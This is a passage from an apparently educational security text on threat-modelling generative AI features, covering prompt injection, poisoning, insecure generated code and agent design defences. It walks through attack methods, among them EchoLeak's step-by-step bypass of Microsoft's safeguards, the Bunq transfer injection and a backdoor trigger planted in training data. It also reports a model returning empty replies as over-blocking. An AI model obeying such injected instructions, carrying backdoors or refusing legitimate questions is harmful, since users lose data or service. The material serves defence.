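One approach is to train the model to follow an instruction hierarchy. The provider's system instructions outrank the developer's, the developer's outrank the user's, and text from web pages or other tools comes last. Engineers create examples in which two levels conflict and reward the model for following the higher one. OpenAI trained a small model, GPT-5 Mini, this way. Its score rose from 0.83 to 0.95 on conflicts between developer and user, and from 0.84 to 0.95 on conflicts between system and user, but stayed at 0.86 on conflicts between system and developer.

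OpenAI lists its checks for side effects under the heading "No capability regressions". Results on science and mathematics questions held steady, but the share of chats in which the new version beat an older model fell from 0.71 to 0.66, and a score for users' preferences fell from 0.46 to 0.40. The extra obedience may have made the model somewhat worse at ordinary conversation.

An instruction hierarchy also depends on the application to label text correctly. If a developer pastes product reviews into the system prompt, any instructions in those reviews get the same priority as the developer's own. A hierarchy doesn't help against a review that only makes false claims about a product, because the review contains no instruction to rank.

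By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.99% of direct attacks in OpenAI's own tests. It resisted 99.79% of indirect attacks, up from 96.23%, which is about 18 times fewer failures. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reported that its predecessor, GPT-5.6, also did well against attacks typed into the chat and worse against those that came through tools and outside content. Indirect attacks are probably harder to resist because an assistant has to use outside text to do its job. If a user says "deal with this email", the model must act on some of the requests in it.

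Results vary considerably with the task and the number of attempts. The table also includes tests by Gray Swan, a company that specialises in attacking AI systems, and figures that VentureBeat took from Anthropic's February 2026 report on Claude Opus 4.6. These all concern indirect injection or models working as agents, and they are not directly comparable.

| Model and task | Attempts | Attacks that succeeded |
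|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, writing code | 200 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, operating a screen, no added safeguards | 1 | 17.8% |
| The same | 200 | 78.6% |
| The same, with safeguards | 200 | 57.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Gray Swan's mix of tasks | 15 | 27.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra, Gray Swan's mix of tasks, with safeguards | 15 | 8.5% |

If every attempt on the screen-operating system had an independent 17.8% chance of success, eight attempts would give a 79% chance of at least one success, but reaching 79% took 200. Attacks must therefore have succeeded almost immediately in some situations and failed repeatedly in others, so an average is a poor guide to how vulnerable a particular product is. A team needs to attack its own feature, with its own data and tasks.

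Repetition also explains part of the gap between OpenAI's tests of Astra and Gray Swan's. A failure rate of 0.21% per attempt would give an attacker about a 3% chance of success over 15 independent attempts. The rest of the gap, up to 8.5%, presumably reflects different attacks and tasks. Gray Swan used 1,810 attacks selected from its competitions, covering coding, computer use and other tools.

Model makers can choose which results to emphasise. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reports that Claude Mythos 5 and its safeguards had become less effective at blocking injections, and objects that Anthropic put this below a reassuring headline. Anthropic had highlighted that Mythos 5 achieved the best result yet on a Gray Swan benchmark. Both statements can be true, because a model can improve on one set of attacks and get worse on another. Anthropic's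 *System Card* (2026) for the next version, Mythos 5.1, again describes the new model as the company's most robust on the external benchmark. Simula found a similar pattern in OpenAI's documents for GPT-5.5, so a buyer should read more than the summary of any of these reports.

Tests with a fixed list of attacks tend to make a defence look stronger than it is, especially if engineers trained the model on similar attacks. Adaptive testers revise their attacks according to how the defence responds, as a determined criminal would, and they generally find weaknesses that a fixed list misses. OpenAI took half of the prompts in its fixed jailbreak tests from an attacking model that it had kept out of training. It also added attackers that adjust over several turns. These precautions are sensible, but OpenAI still chose the attackers.

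Irarrázaval's public test is the most encouraging independent evidence. More than 2,000 people sent over 6,000 emails, and the assistant, which ran on Claude Opus 4.6, never revealed the secret. If the emails were a fair sample of attacks, zero successes in 6,000 would put the true success rate below about one in 2,000. But the assistant was instructed not to reply, so most attackers learned nothing from a failure. At first it also read emails in batches, and obvious attacks made it more likely to treat the rest as suspicious. Irarrázaval later had it read each email separately. When the same model operated a screen, 17.8% of single attempts succeeded. The test therefore supports only the narrower conclusion that a good model with one secret and a clear rule can resist attacks from many people.

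Filters form another layer of defence. For jailbreaks, OpenAI combines the model's own refusals with classifiers that detect abuse and later investigation of suspicious accounts. In its tests, Astra by itself refused 91.5% of requests for help with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, so the classifiers and investigations are still needed for the requests the model doesn't refuse.

David C warns against filters that search for known phrases, because an attacker can keep rewording an instruction. More flexible classifiers miss some attacks and flag some honest text. If 100 of a shop's million reviews contain injections, a filter that catches 95% of them and wrongly flags 1% of honest reviews would remove 95 attacks and about 10,000 honest reviews. David C says that telling the model clearly which text is data has fewer drawbacks and helps somewhat, as long as nobody relies on it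 to block attacks.

A defence can also do harm by blocking too much. In tests by the security company Reco, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 earned nearly the same safety score but responded differently. Opus 4.8 usually explained what was wrong and declined, while Fable 5 returned an empty reply 61% of the time. If the shop's assistant behaved like Fable 5, a seller could plant an obvious injection in a rival's reviews to stop the assistant from answering customers' questions about the rival's product. This would be a denial of service, which Greshake and colleagues listed among the consequences of injection in 2023.

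### Attacks on real users

The hidden text in manuscripts and résumés already shows that people outside the laboratory attempt prompt injection. According to *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026), criminals were developing tools for indirect injection against AI agents by August 2026. The same month, *Prompt Injections Just Proved Something SEO Has Known For 25 Years* (Walsh, 2026) discussed a US court filing that contained white-on-white text, a trick website owners once used to fool search engines.

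*Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reports on a phishing campaign that the security company Barracuda described in October 2026. Each email targeted both the reader and the reader's AI assistant. It looked like internal correspondence and came from a public-sector domain, which helped it get past filters that judge a sender's reputation. The message included a password-protected attachment, whose contents email scanners often cannot see, and the password to open it. It also contained hidden instructions that could make the assistant present the email as genuine or urgent in its summary of the inbox.

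The two parts work together because someone who would have ignored the email may open it if the assistant, which seems neutral, recommends it. Barracuda did not say how widespread the campaign was, and finding such an email does not establish that any assistant followed its instructions. It is good evidence, though, that attackers now think the attempt is worth adding a few hidden lines, which takes almost no effort.

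Barracuda advises companies to strip hidden elements and invisible characters from a message before a model reads it. Removing them is more dependable than searching for suspicious phrases, because a legitimate email rarely needs text that its reader cannot see. It would not have stopped the attack in the transfer to the Bunq customer, which used a visible field.

David C also recommends logging the model's inputs and outputs, since attackers usually need several attempts to get an injection right. With indirect injection, they may practise on their own accounts. A criminal could open a bank account, send it small transfers and ask the assistant about them until the wording worked. Monitoring therefore has to cover injections that users appear to be aiming only at their own accounts.

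Another of Barracuda's examples was an invoice with a hidden instruction for the assistant to add an urgent task to change a supplier's bank details. The company recommends human approval for such changes. Approval works best if the employee calls the supplier on a number already on file, because this protects the payment even if the email has misled both the assistant and the employee.

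## From 2021: generated text, code and images as a source of harm

A threat model needs an entry for a generative feature's output as well as for prompt injection, because the output can do damage even when nobody has attacked the input. The output may run as code in a browser, depict a real person who has never used the product, or repeat memorised training data. A business that uses a hosted model is still responsible for handling its output securely, according to OWASP AI Exchange's *AI Security Overview*, a guide by more than 170 contributors.

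### Output that other software interprets

*LLMs in Applications*, a post by the security testing firm Include Security, advises developers to treat all model output as untrusted data. The advice covers even harmless output, because many programs read certain characters as commands.

Suppose a seller gives the online shop's listing tool a photograph and the words "quiet blender, a chef's favourite". The tool adds its own instructions and sends everything to the model, which returns a title, a name for the image file and a description. The shop stores the title in a database, runs a command on its server to resize the photograph and displays the description on the product page.

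| Destination | What the model wrote | What could happen | Protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Database | `Chef's Blender` | The apostrophe ends the text early, and the database reads the rest as part of a command | Parameterised query |
| Server's command line | `blender & jug.jpg` | The ampersand ends one command and starts another | No command line, and a sandbox |
| Browser | `<b>Quiet</b> motor` | The browser obeys the tag and makes the word bold | Encoding |

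The database needs the same parameterised query as the review form, so that it stores the apostrophe as an ordinary character.

On the server, the shop can start the image program directly and pass it the file name as a single item, so that nothing interprets the ampersand. Better still, the shop's own code can name the file after the product number. The image program should also run in a sandbox, an isolated environment that has no access to passwords or the network and limits time and memory. This contains the damage if a malicious photograph exploits a fault in the program.

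The shop encodes the description for the browser by replacing `<` with `&lt;` and `>` with `&gt;`. Customers then see the tags instead of bold type, which looks untidy, but nothing in the description can run as code. If the shop wants bold type, it can allow that one tag and encode the rest. It should keep the original text in the database and encode it when building the page, because an email or a phone app needs different treatment.

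In some features the model writes the whole command, such as a database query when a seller asks which blender sold best in May. A placeholder doesn't help there, but the shop can run the query from a database account that can read only that seller's sales, and stop it if it runs for more than a few seconds. Include Security advises against using model output in system calls at all, which is the simplest rule for a product that doesn't need to.

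A displayed reply can also carry stolen data out, but that threat mainly concerns assistants with access to private records.

### Flaws in generated code

GitHub Copilot, which suggests code as a programmer types, appeared in 2021. An early study found vulnerabilities in roughly 40% of its suggestions in security-sensitive situations, according to *Prompt Structure Redistributes, Not Reduces* (2026).

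Some later figures are higher, but they come from different tests. *Security of LLM-generated Code* (2026) reports flaws in at least 73% of snippets from seven tools, though it tested old models such as Claude 3 and GPT-4o. *Security Vulnerability Patterns in AI-Generated Code* (Kahn and Hastings, 2026) reports exploitable flaws in every automation script collected from ChatGPT, Microsoft Copilot and Google Gemini, but Claude Code reviewed the scripts, and a thorough reviewer can find some flaw in most code. Results also depend heavily on how the code is checked. On one set of Copilot programs, an automatic scanner found the expected weakness in 18% of samples, while people found it in 74%.

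That comparison comes from Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues (2026), in *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?*, who ran the code to see what it did. They had 32 models complete 119 short programming tasks 100 times each, without mentioning security. One test checked that each program worked, and another gave it a malicious input. They then calculated:

gap = share of programs that work − share that work and are secure

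For OpenAI's flagship models, the gap fell from about 30% with GPT-4o to about 10% with GPT-5, and was 13% with GPT-5.6 Sol. For Google's, it changed little, from about 31% with Gemini 1.5 Pro to 28% with Gemini 3.1 Pro, even though the share of programs that worked rose from 69% to 94%. Newer models produced more secure code overall, but about three in ten of Gemini 3.1 Pro's working programs were still insecure. Developers have less reason to read a program closely if it works. Both companies have released newer models since.

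Some flaws appeared in nearly every model's code. One was log injection, in which a program writes a user's text to a log without removing line breaks. On the review form, this could let a customer add a false entry to the log that should prove who deleted a review. Other flaws came back in newer models. When a task involved searching text, code from recent flagship models often treated the user's search term as a pattern, and a carefully chosen pattern can keep a server busy for a very long time.

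The choice of library also made a large difference. In one task, the program had to check the digital signature on a token, such as the one that shows a customer has logged in. Among working programs, 73% of those in Go were insecure, compared with 4% in Python. The usual Python library reads a token only if the programmer specifies which signature method to accept, so the models specified it. A team can therefore give its coding assistant libraries that are safe by default. Rewording requests seems less promising, since *Prompt Structure Redistributes, Not Reduces* concludes that changing a prompt's structure moves weaknesses around without reducing them.

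People write insecure code too, so the fair comparison is between generated code and what a team would otherwise have written. *LLMs + Security = Trouble* (2026) cites several studies in which generated code had more security problems than human code, but also notes that language models are getting better at finding unknown vulnerabilities. A second model may therefore be useful for reviewing code. Santos de Moura and colleagues recommend repeating security checks after every change of model, because an upgrade can bring back a flaw that the previous version avoided.

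### Packages that do not exist

Most programs rely on packages, ready-made components that developers download from public registries such as PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. A model may recommend a package that doesn't exist. An attacker who notices this can register the name and upload malicious code, which runs on the computer of any developer who follows the recommendation. Seth Larson of the Python Software Foundation named the attack "slopsquatting", according to *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code* (2026).

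Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, put about 40,000 programming questions to each of five models in April 2026. Between 3.6% and 5.0% of the packages they mentioned did not exist. In a 2024 study with the same questions, the averages were 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open ones. All five models had 104 invented package names in common, so an attacker who registered one of these could reach customers of several AI companies.

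Within about six months, people had registered only 25 of the 2,282 invented names (1.1%). At least one of the new packages contained malware, but researchers or defenders may have registered others to reserve the names. The models also recommended at least 23 names that attackers had previously used to distribute malware. Churilov's list of shared names was accidentally public for most of this period. Those names were registered no more often than the rest, but the comparison was too small to detect a rise from 1% to anything below about 10%.

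Checking that a package exists is not enough to stop the attack. Raj and Sahu (2026), in *Names Can Hurt*, tested coding models that run on a developer's own computer and found that half the suspicious names already belonged to low-quality lookalikes of well-known projects. One was "pil". Python programmers load the image library Pillow under the name PIL, so a model can write correct code and still lead someone to install the wrong package.

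*PackMonitor* (2026) describes a defence that checks package names while the model is writing. This can prevent the model from inventing names, but if the check relies on the public registry, it will accept an invented name once an attacker has registered it. A list of approved packages is safer. It slows developers down only when they want a package that isn't on the list, which is also when a person should check the package's age, maintainers and source.

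### Invented facts

Models also invent facts about the world. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, introduced a test with 6,000 questions on 42 topics that penalises wrong answers but not admissions of ignorance. The testing firm Artificial Analysis, where they work, calculates a model's hallucination rate as follows:

hallucination rate = wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

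The rate therefore measures how often a model guesses wrongly when it cannot give the correct answer. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports rates of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol in November 2026, both at maximum effort. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* lists the lowest rate as 4%, for two of Google's Gemini 4 models. If two models each answered 700 of 1,000 questions correctly, the one with a 59% rate would give 177 wrong answers and the one with a 4% rate would give 12.

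A model can have a low rate without answering many questions correctly. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, had a rate of 8%, close to the best. Claude Fable 5.2 answered the most questions correctly, at 79%. A shop should consider both figures, since a model that responds "I don't know" too often is of little use and one that guesses can mislead customers.

The test measures what models can answer without looking anything up, whereas a listing tool can use the seller's product data. The risk is greatest when that data is incomplete. If nobody has recorded whether the jug is dishwasher-safe, a model that tends to guess may generate a claim that it is. Ordinary code can compare each number and safety claim in a description with the product record and hold back anything that has no match. The Air Canada case suggests this check is worth doing, because a customer may reasonably rely on what the shop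 publishes.

### Sexualised images of real people

Users can also use a generative feature to harm other people. In early 2026, users of Grok, Elon Musk's chatbot, had it produce nude images of people who had not consented. Brussels Signal's *EU bans AI ‘nudifier’ apps and delays wider AI Act rules* (2026) reports that global outrage over these images preceded a European ban on "nudifier" apps. Michael McNamara, who helped steer the law through the European Parliament, said the victims of such apps were overwhelmingly women, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act*.

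Classic threat modelling can easily miss this kind of abuse because the user has a valid account and asks for something the feature can make. The victim may have no account, so no element of the data-flow diagram represents her. When a team lists who the system could harm, it should therefore include the people who might appear in generated images.

The EU AI Act's ban on nudification apps has applied since 2 December 2026 (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026). It covers realistic images, video and audio that show an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activity without that person's explicit consent. It also covers child sexual abuse material. Companies that break the ban face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, 2026).

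Besides purpose-built apps, the ban applies to systems that companies put on the market without reasonable measures to prevent such images (Law Society of Ireland, *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps*, 2026). Kitson's *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (2026) gives safe prompt design and abuse detection as examples of these measures. How much protection counts as reasonable will become clearer only as regulators apply the law.

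If an ordinary shop let customers upload photographs of themselves to a virtual fitting room for swimwear, one of them could upload a photograph of a colleague instead. The shop could reduce the risk by showing the clothes on a generic figure instead of a real person. If it kept using customers' photographs, it could offer only its own garments, disallow free-text requests, and check each finished image before displaying it. It would also need a way for people without accounts to report an image, and records linking each image to the account that made it.

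### Whether harmful content is a security matter

Security teams have reasons to leave harmful content to other people. Judging it takes knowledge of law and moderation, and users may be able to produce it without bypassing any access control. Listing every offensive sentence a generator could write would also make threats such as password theft harder to find in the threat model.

Whether a harmful output is a security problem depends partly on how a team defines security. The OWASP AI Exchange's definition covers unauthorised use and modification, and it counts manipulating a model's behaviour in unwanted ways as modification. A jailbreak that defeats an image filter clearly fits this definition. A harmful image made in response to a plain request fits only if the operator's rules forbid it, which would make the request an unauthorised use. An operator with weaker rules would therefore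 count fewer security problems, although the victim would suffer the same harm.

It seems more useful to ask whether someone could cause the harm deliberately and whether a design change would make that harder. Sexualised images meet both conditions, as the fitting room example shows, and EU law now requires companies to take preventive measures. They therefore belong in the threat model, although a moderation or legal team may be better placed to handle the response. Ordinary quality testing can deal with an occasional rude sentence that nobody tried to provoke.

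### Impersonation and provenance marks

A seller could use an image generator to fake a celebrity's endorsement of a blender, and a criminal could use a voice generator to imitate a manager asking for a payment. The ban on intimate images does not cover these cases. Other EU rules have applied since 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). They require labels on deepfakes (images, video or audio made or altered with AI) and machine-readable marks on generated content. Jarovsky notes that generative systems on the market before that date had until 2 December to start marking their output.

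One way to mark an image is to attach a signed record of which tool made it. The signature reveals any change to the record but cannot stop someone from deleting it. Websites often delete the record by accident when they resize a picture, and a screenshot doesn't include it. A watermark is harder to lose because it is a hidden pattern in the content itself, although heavy editing can still damage it.

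Software can watermark the text it generates by biasing its choice of words. At each step, it uses a secret key to divide the possible next tokens into two halves, then slightly favours one half. Ordinary text takes about 50% of its tokens from the favoured halves. If watermarked text takes 60%, a 400-token description would contain about 240 favoured tokens, compared with 200 expected by chance. That difference is four standard deviations, which is strong evidence of a watermark. A 25-token title would contain about 15, compared with 12.5 expected by chance. That difference is only one standard deviation, which is too small to show whether the title is watermarked. Someone could also remove most of the pattern by having another model rewrite the text.

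A missing mark proves very little, since the content may come from a tool that adds none. A valid mark shows where the content came from, but not whether it is accurate or whether the person pictured agreed to it. Marks could help a fraudster if customers learned to treat every unmarked picture as genuine. They are more useful to the operator, who can use them to recognise its own feature's output when someone reports an image, or to keep generated text out of future training data. The shop should check that its own image resizing preserves the marks.

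### Large bills at the operator's expense

Each request to a generative feature costs the operator money, so an attacker can do damage just by using it heavily. Others may simply want free access to a good model. GPT-6.2 Sol costs $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, according to Artificial Analysis. If the shop's listing tool uses it, each request costs:

input tokens × $0.000002 + output tokens × $0.00001

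| Request | Input tokens | Output tokens | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary listing | 1,500 | 500 | $0.008 |
| Abusive request without limits | 100,000 | 10,000 | $0.30 |
| Largest request with limits | 4,000 | 1,000 | $0.018 |

At one abusive request per second, the bill would reach $25,920 a day. GPT-6.2 Astra costs four times as much per token, so the same requests would cost $103,680 a day. OpenAI offers a large discount on input it has recently processed, but an attacker can prevent the discount by changing the text each time.

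Limits on length reduce the cost of the most expensive request from 30 cents to less than two. The output limit should include the tokens a model uses to reason before it answers, because the operator pays for these even if nobody sees them. If the shop also limits each account to 50 requests a day, one account can cost it at most 90 cents a day. An attacker would then need 28,800 accounts to reach the original bill.

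The shop can also set a daily budget for the whole tool, but an attacker could then turn the cost attack into a denial of service. With a budget of $200, an attacker with 223 accounts could use it all up and leave honest sellers without the tool. Reserving part of the budget for established sellers would keep the tool running for them, and an alert at half the usual daily budget would give staff time to react.

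### Poisoned training data

A generative feature can also produce harmful output because someone tampered with its model's training data. Researchers had usually measured such attacks by the percentage of training data that an attacker controls, as studies of recommenders do with fake users. That made large models seem safer, since even a small percentage of their data is a huge amount of text.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* by training 72 language models from scratch. The models had between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and the larger ones learned from proportionally more text. The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. Each contained an extract from an ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then several hundred randomly chosen tokens.

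The aim was to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only after a trigger. The model was supposed to write normally until it met the trigger phrase, then produce gibberish. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, so the number needed did not grow with the model, at least in this range. For the largest model, those 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the training text. Ordinary tests would be unlikely to reveal the backdoor, because testers would not know the phrase.

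Gibberish is fairly harmless and easy to measure. Souly and colleagues did not test whether the backdoor would survive the further training that turns a raw model into a safe assistant, and in a related experiment, more training on clean text slowly weakened a different backdoor. They also left open whether complex behaviour, such as inserting a vulnerability into code under certain conditions, would take more documents. Commercial models may be much larger than 13 billion parameters. An attacker would also have to get the documents into the training data, although Souly and colleagues cite earlier researchers who argue that people could do this by editing public web pages.

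A shop cannot inspect the training data of a model it rents, but it can control the data it uses for fine-tuning. Souly and colleagues also tested poisoning at this stage. They fine-tuned an existing model to refuse harmful requests, but included poisoned examples in which it complied whenever a trigger was present. Whether the attack worked again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the clean data grew from 1,000 examples to 100,000.

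If the shop fine-tuned its listing tool on past product descriptions, sellers would be writing its training data, and a large seller could easily have several hundred listings. Adding more honest descriptions might not dilute a planted pattern. The shop should instead limit how many examples come from any one seller, remove near-duplicates and look for unusual phrases that recur across descriptions. It should also keep a copy of the earlier model and a record of which descriptions went into each version, so that it can revert if the tool starts producing bad output.

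## From 2023: assistants connected to private data and tools

An injected instruction can only make an assistant do things it is already able to do. When chatbots could only produce text, the result was usually an embarrassing or misleading reply. In 2023 developers began connecting them to email, files and other services, and researchers soon used those connections to extract private data.

Developers call these connections tools. A tool is a function that a model can request, such as one that sends an email or queries a database. The application describes each tool in the context. When the model's output includes a request to use one, ordinary code in the application runs the tool and adds the result to the context, and the model continues. The application can refuse any request, so a defender can still intervene after an injection has misled the model.

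### Three conditions for theft

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, named three conditions that together let an outsider steal data through an assistant:

- it has access to private data
- it reads content that an attacker could have written
- it can send data out

Removing an assistant's access to private data, its exposure to untrusted text, or its ability to send data out blocks this kind of theft. Without private data, the assistant has nothing worth stealing. If it reads only trusted text, it never receives the attacker's instruction. If it cannot send data out, it may gather the secrets but cannot deliver them to the attacker.

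Read-only access to the web also lets an assistant send data out, which is easy to overlook. A web address can contain data, and requesting a page or an image delivers that data to the server. *Flowsh* (Kim, Trampert and colleagues, 2026) mentions OpenAI agents that had read-only access to the web and still managed to write to a public wiki.

Willison lists 17 products, including ChatGPT, Google Bard and Slack, in which researchers had found this kind of vulnerability since April 2023. The vendors usually closed the outward channel, which was the practical choice because people often want an assistant that can use private data and outside text.

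Vendors cannot do the same for combinations that users assemble. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common standard for connecting tools to an assistant, and a user can add one tool that reads private files and another that fetches web pages, each of which may be reasonable alone. GitHub's own MCP tool met all three conditions by itself, since it could read public comments from strangers, open private code and publish proposed changes.

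The conditions describe theft only. Other harms remain when one of them is missing.

| Missing condition | Example | Harm that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Private data | A shop assistant reads reviews and fills baskets | False advice, unwanted items |
| Untrusted content | An assistant reads only what a company's staff write | The model's own mistakes, dishonest staff |
| Outward channel | An assistant edits files but has no network access | Deleted or altered files, false answers |

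### EchoLeak: from an email to a stolen document

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using their email, files and chats. Only employees can use it, but anyone can email an employee. In January 2025 Aim Labs, a security research group, found that this was enough to steal data. Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, gives the finders' account:

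1. The attacker sends an employee an email that reads like ordinary business instructions.
2. The employee later asks Copilot about something at work, and Copilot retrieves the email along with internal documents.
3. The model follows the email's instructions, picks out the most sensitive information in its context and puts it into the address of an image.
4. The employee's browser tries to load the image, which sends the information to the attacker.

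The employee did not have to click anything, but did have to ask a question that retrieved the email. The researchers made this likely by writing a long email with sections on common office topics, so that many different questions would match at least one section.

Microsoft had several safeguards in place, and the attack got past each of them.

| Safeguard | Why it failed |
|---|---|
| A classifier that looked for injected instructions | The email addressed its human reader and never mentioned AI |
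| A filter that removed external links from replies | It did not recognise an alternative way of writing them |
| A list of sites from which the page could load images | A Microsoft service on the list would fetch other addresses on request |
| References to the sources of an answer | The email asked its "recipient" not to mention it |

Copilot crossed the trust boundary between the outside email and the internal documents by putting both into one context. The attacker used the employee's authority to read company files. No access control failed in the usual sense, because Copilot opened only what the employee could have opened. The image request then carried the data out.

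Aim reported the flaw privately. Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May 2025, so customers had nothing to install, and published an advisory on 11 June. TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit* gives the flaw's severity score as 9.3 out of 10. Ravia writes that Microsoft confirmed no customers were affected, and that no setting could have prevented the attack. A company could still have reduced the possible loss by limiting what each employee could open.

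*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) calls the attack the first real-world exploit of its kind and describes earlier prompt injections as largely theoretical. This is hard to reconcile with Willison's list, which goes back two years. The attack was "real-world" in the sense that researchers demonstrated it on a live product, but nobody is known to have used it for theft. It was new in combining several bypasses so that the victim did not have to click a link.

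### Bunq: two cents and a false security check

An instruction in the description of a €0.02 transfer made Bunq's assistant reply with a fake request from the bank to log in again. Vissers and Van hamme note that such a message can quote the customer's real transactions, which an ordinary phishing email cannot.

The trust boundary here ran through a single database record. The bank had generated the amount and date, but a stranger had written the description, and the assistant received them together. The attacker used the assistant's access to the account and made a false request appear to come from the bank. The outward channel was the customer, who would have had to respond to that request before the attacker gained anything. A team that looks only for automatic network requests would miss this channel.

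Bunq already had filters, but they missed the text because it looked like an ordinary transaction description and became harmful only when the assistant used it in a reply. Blue41, which found the flaw, discussed several remedies with the bank: passing fewer transaction fields to the model, separating data from instructions, restricting links in replies and monitoring for odd behaviour. They then tested the bank's changes together and found that they worked. The demonstration was controlled and no customer lost money, but the account comes from a company that sells such monitoring.

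Blue41 also published a version of the case study without the bank's name, in which it recommends leaving a field out of the context unless the customer's question needs it. For example, the assistant can add up last month's spending without payment descriptions, but it needs them if the customer asks what a payment was for. This control therefore reduces the number of conversations at risk but doesn't remove the flaw.

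### Poisoned retrieval collections

An attacker can also plant text in the collection an assistant searches, such as a help centre or a company wiki. The text may simply give a false answer to a question people are likely to ask.

Many retrieval systems turn each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, do the same with the question, and fetch the passages whose numbers are closest. *ShieldRAG* (2026) explains that a poisoned document therefore has to succeed twice, first by getting fetched and then by shaping the reply:

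chance of success = chance of retrieval × chance that the model then adopts the claim

If the system fetches a planted document for 60% of the relevant questions, and the model bases its answer on it in half of those cases, the attack succeeds for 30% of the questions. A defender can lower that figure by reducing either rate.

*Architecture Matters* (2026) traces how attackers' methods changed. Zou and colleagues' PoisonedRAG joined a passage stating the false answer to text that closely matched the question. Later methods produced prose that reads like an encyclopaedia entry. AuthChain uses a single document that cites evidence and sounds authoritative enough to compete with the genuine ones. *RAGSentinel* (2026) argues that a defence that judges only wording is at a disadvantage, because the attacker controls all of it.

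The origin of a document is harder to fake. Suppose the online shop lets sellers upload manuals, and its assistant searches them together with the shop's own policies. A seller could upload a "manual" that says customers must return blenders within three days. The shop can have the assistant answer questions about returns using only pages that its own staff wrote. ShieldRAG's tests assume that the attacker can add documents to the collection, which the paper describes as realistic for open or loosely managed sources. A threat model should list who can write to each source to check whether that assumption holds.

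*A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) points out that poison in a collection can persist across questions and sessions, so one upload may mislead many people. Such poison is easier to remove than poison in a model's training data, because the shop can delete the document without retraining the model. Staff also need to delete any summaries or stored memories the assistant has made from it.

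### Access rights lost in the index

An assistant can expose restricted documents without an attacker or prompt injection. The application usually copies documents into an index so that it can search them quickly, and the copies don't necessarily keep the original files' access restrictions. If the assistant searches the index with an account that can read everything, any employee who asks about salaries may get an answer from a personnel department spreadsheet that only five people are allowed to open.

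The application should store each document's permissions with every passage it copies and apply them before the search results reach the model. Telling the model to keep salaries confidential is not enough, because the figures would already be in its context and it might reveal them. Permissions also change, so if an employee leaves a project on Monday and the index updates on Friday, the assistant can disclose the project's files to them for four days unless it checks permissions in the original system when they ask a question.

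OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode*, a help page about a restrictive setting in ChatGPT, notes that searching an existing index can avoid some of the outbound requests that a live connection makes. A team may therefore have to weigh the more up-to-date permissions that a live check provides against the risk of adding an outbound channel. That risk should be small if the check goes only to the company's own document system.

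Correct permissions would not have stopped EchoLeak, because the victim was entitled to read the stolen data, but permissions do determine how much an attacker can steal from one person.

### Limiting what a misled assistant can do

Willison is sceptical of filters said to stop 95% of attacks, because he considers 95% a failing grade in web security. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) assumes that the model will sometimes follow an injection. It argues that once an assistant has read untrusted text, that text must be unable to trigger any harmful action.

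The simplest part of this is least privilege, which means giving each component only the access its job requires. An assistant that summarises email needs to read messages but not to send or delete them. If the shop's assistant takes the customer's identity from the login when it looks up an order, an injection can't make it retrieve someone else's order.

Developers can also separate the component that reads untrusted text from the one that takes actions. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe six designs, most of which do this in some form.

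| Design | How it works | What an attacker may still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Cause a wrong choice, if the attacker writes the request |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before it reads outside text | Change what those calls contain |
| Map-reduce | A separate model call reads each document and returns, say, only yes or no | Get their own document misjudged |
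| Dual model | One model reads and has no tools; the other acts, using placeholders for what the first one found | Change the value behind a placeholder |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a program first, and the program handles the outside text | Change the data that passes through the program |
| Context minimisation | The application removes the user's message once it has served its purpose | Influence the step for which the message was needed |

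Suppose a user asks an assistant to email today's calendar to their boss. If the assistant follows a fixed plan, an injection in a calendar entry cannot add a second recipient, but it can change the schedule the boss receives. *PlanGuard* (2026), which checks an assistant's actions against a plan made without access to outside text, has a similar weakness. If the user says "Pay the bill in the email", PlanGuard can confirm that a payment is expected, but not the amount or the recipient. Ordinary code has to compare those details with a trusted record, such as the account number already on file for the supplier.

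Allowing only fixed destinations limits where data can go. The calendar assistant could offer only addresses from the company directory, and the shop could let its chat page load images only from the shop's own server. EchoLeak shows why a list of approved sites needs checking, since a single relay on the list can forward data to any other site. Sites that host many people's content, such as GitHub, are also poor choices, because approving them allows the attacker's pages there too.

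Human approval suits actions that have serious effects and are hard to undo, but it works poorly as a general safeguard. Kim and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that users approve about 93% of the permission requests from its coding assistant, Claude Code, and pay less attention as the requests pile up. Most of those requests were presumably harmless, so the 93% alone does not prove carelessness, but falling attention makes users more likely to approve a malicious request.

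### Labels that travel with the data

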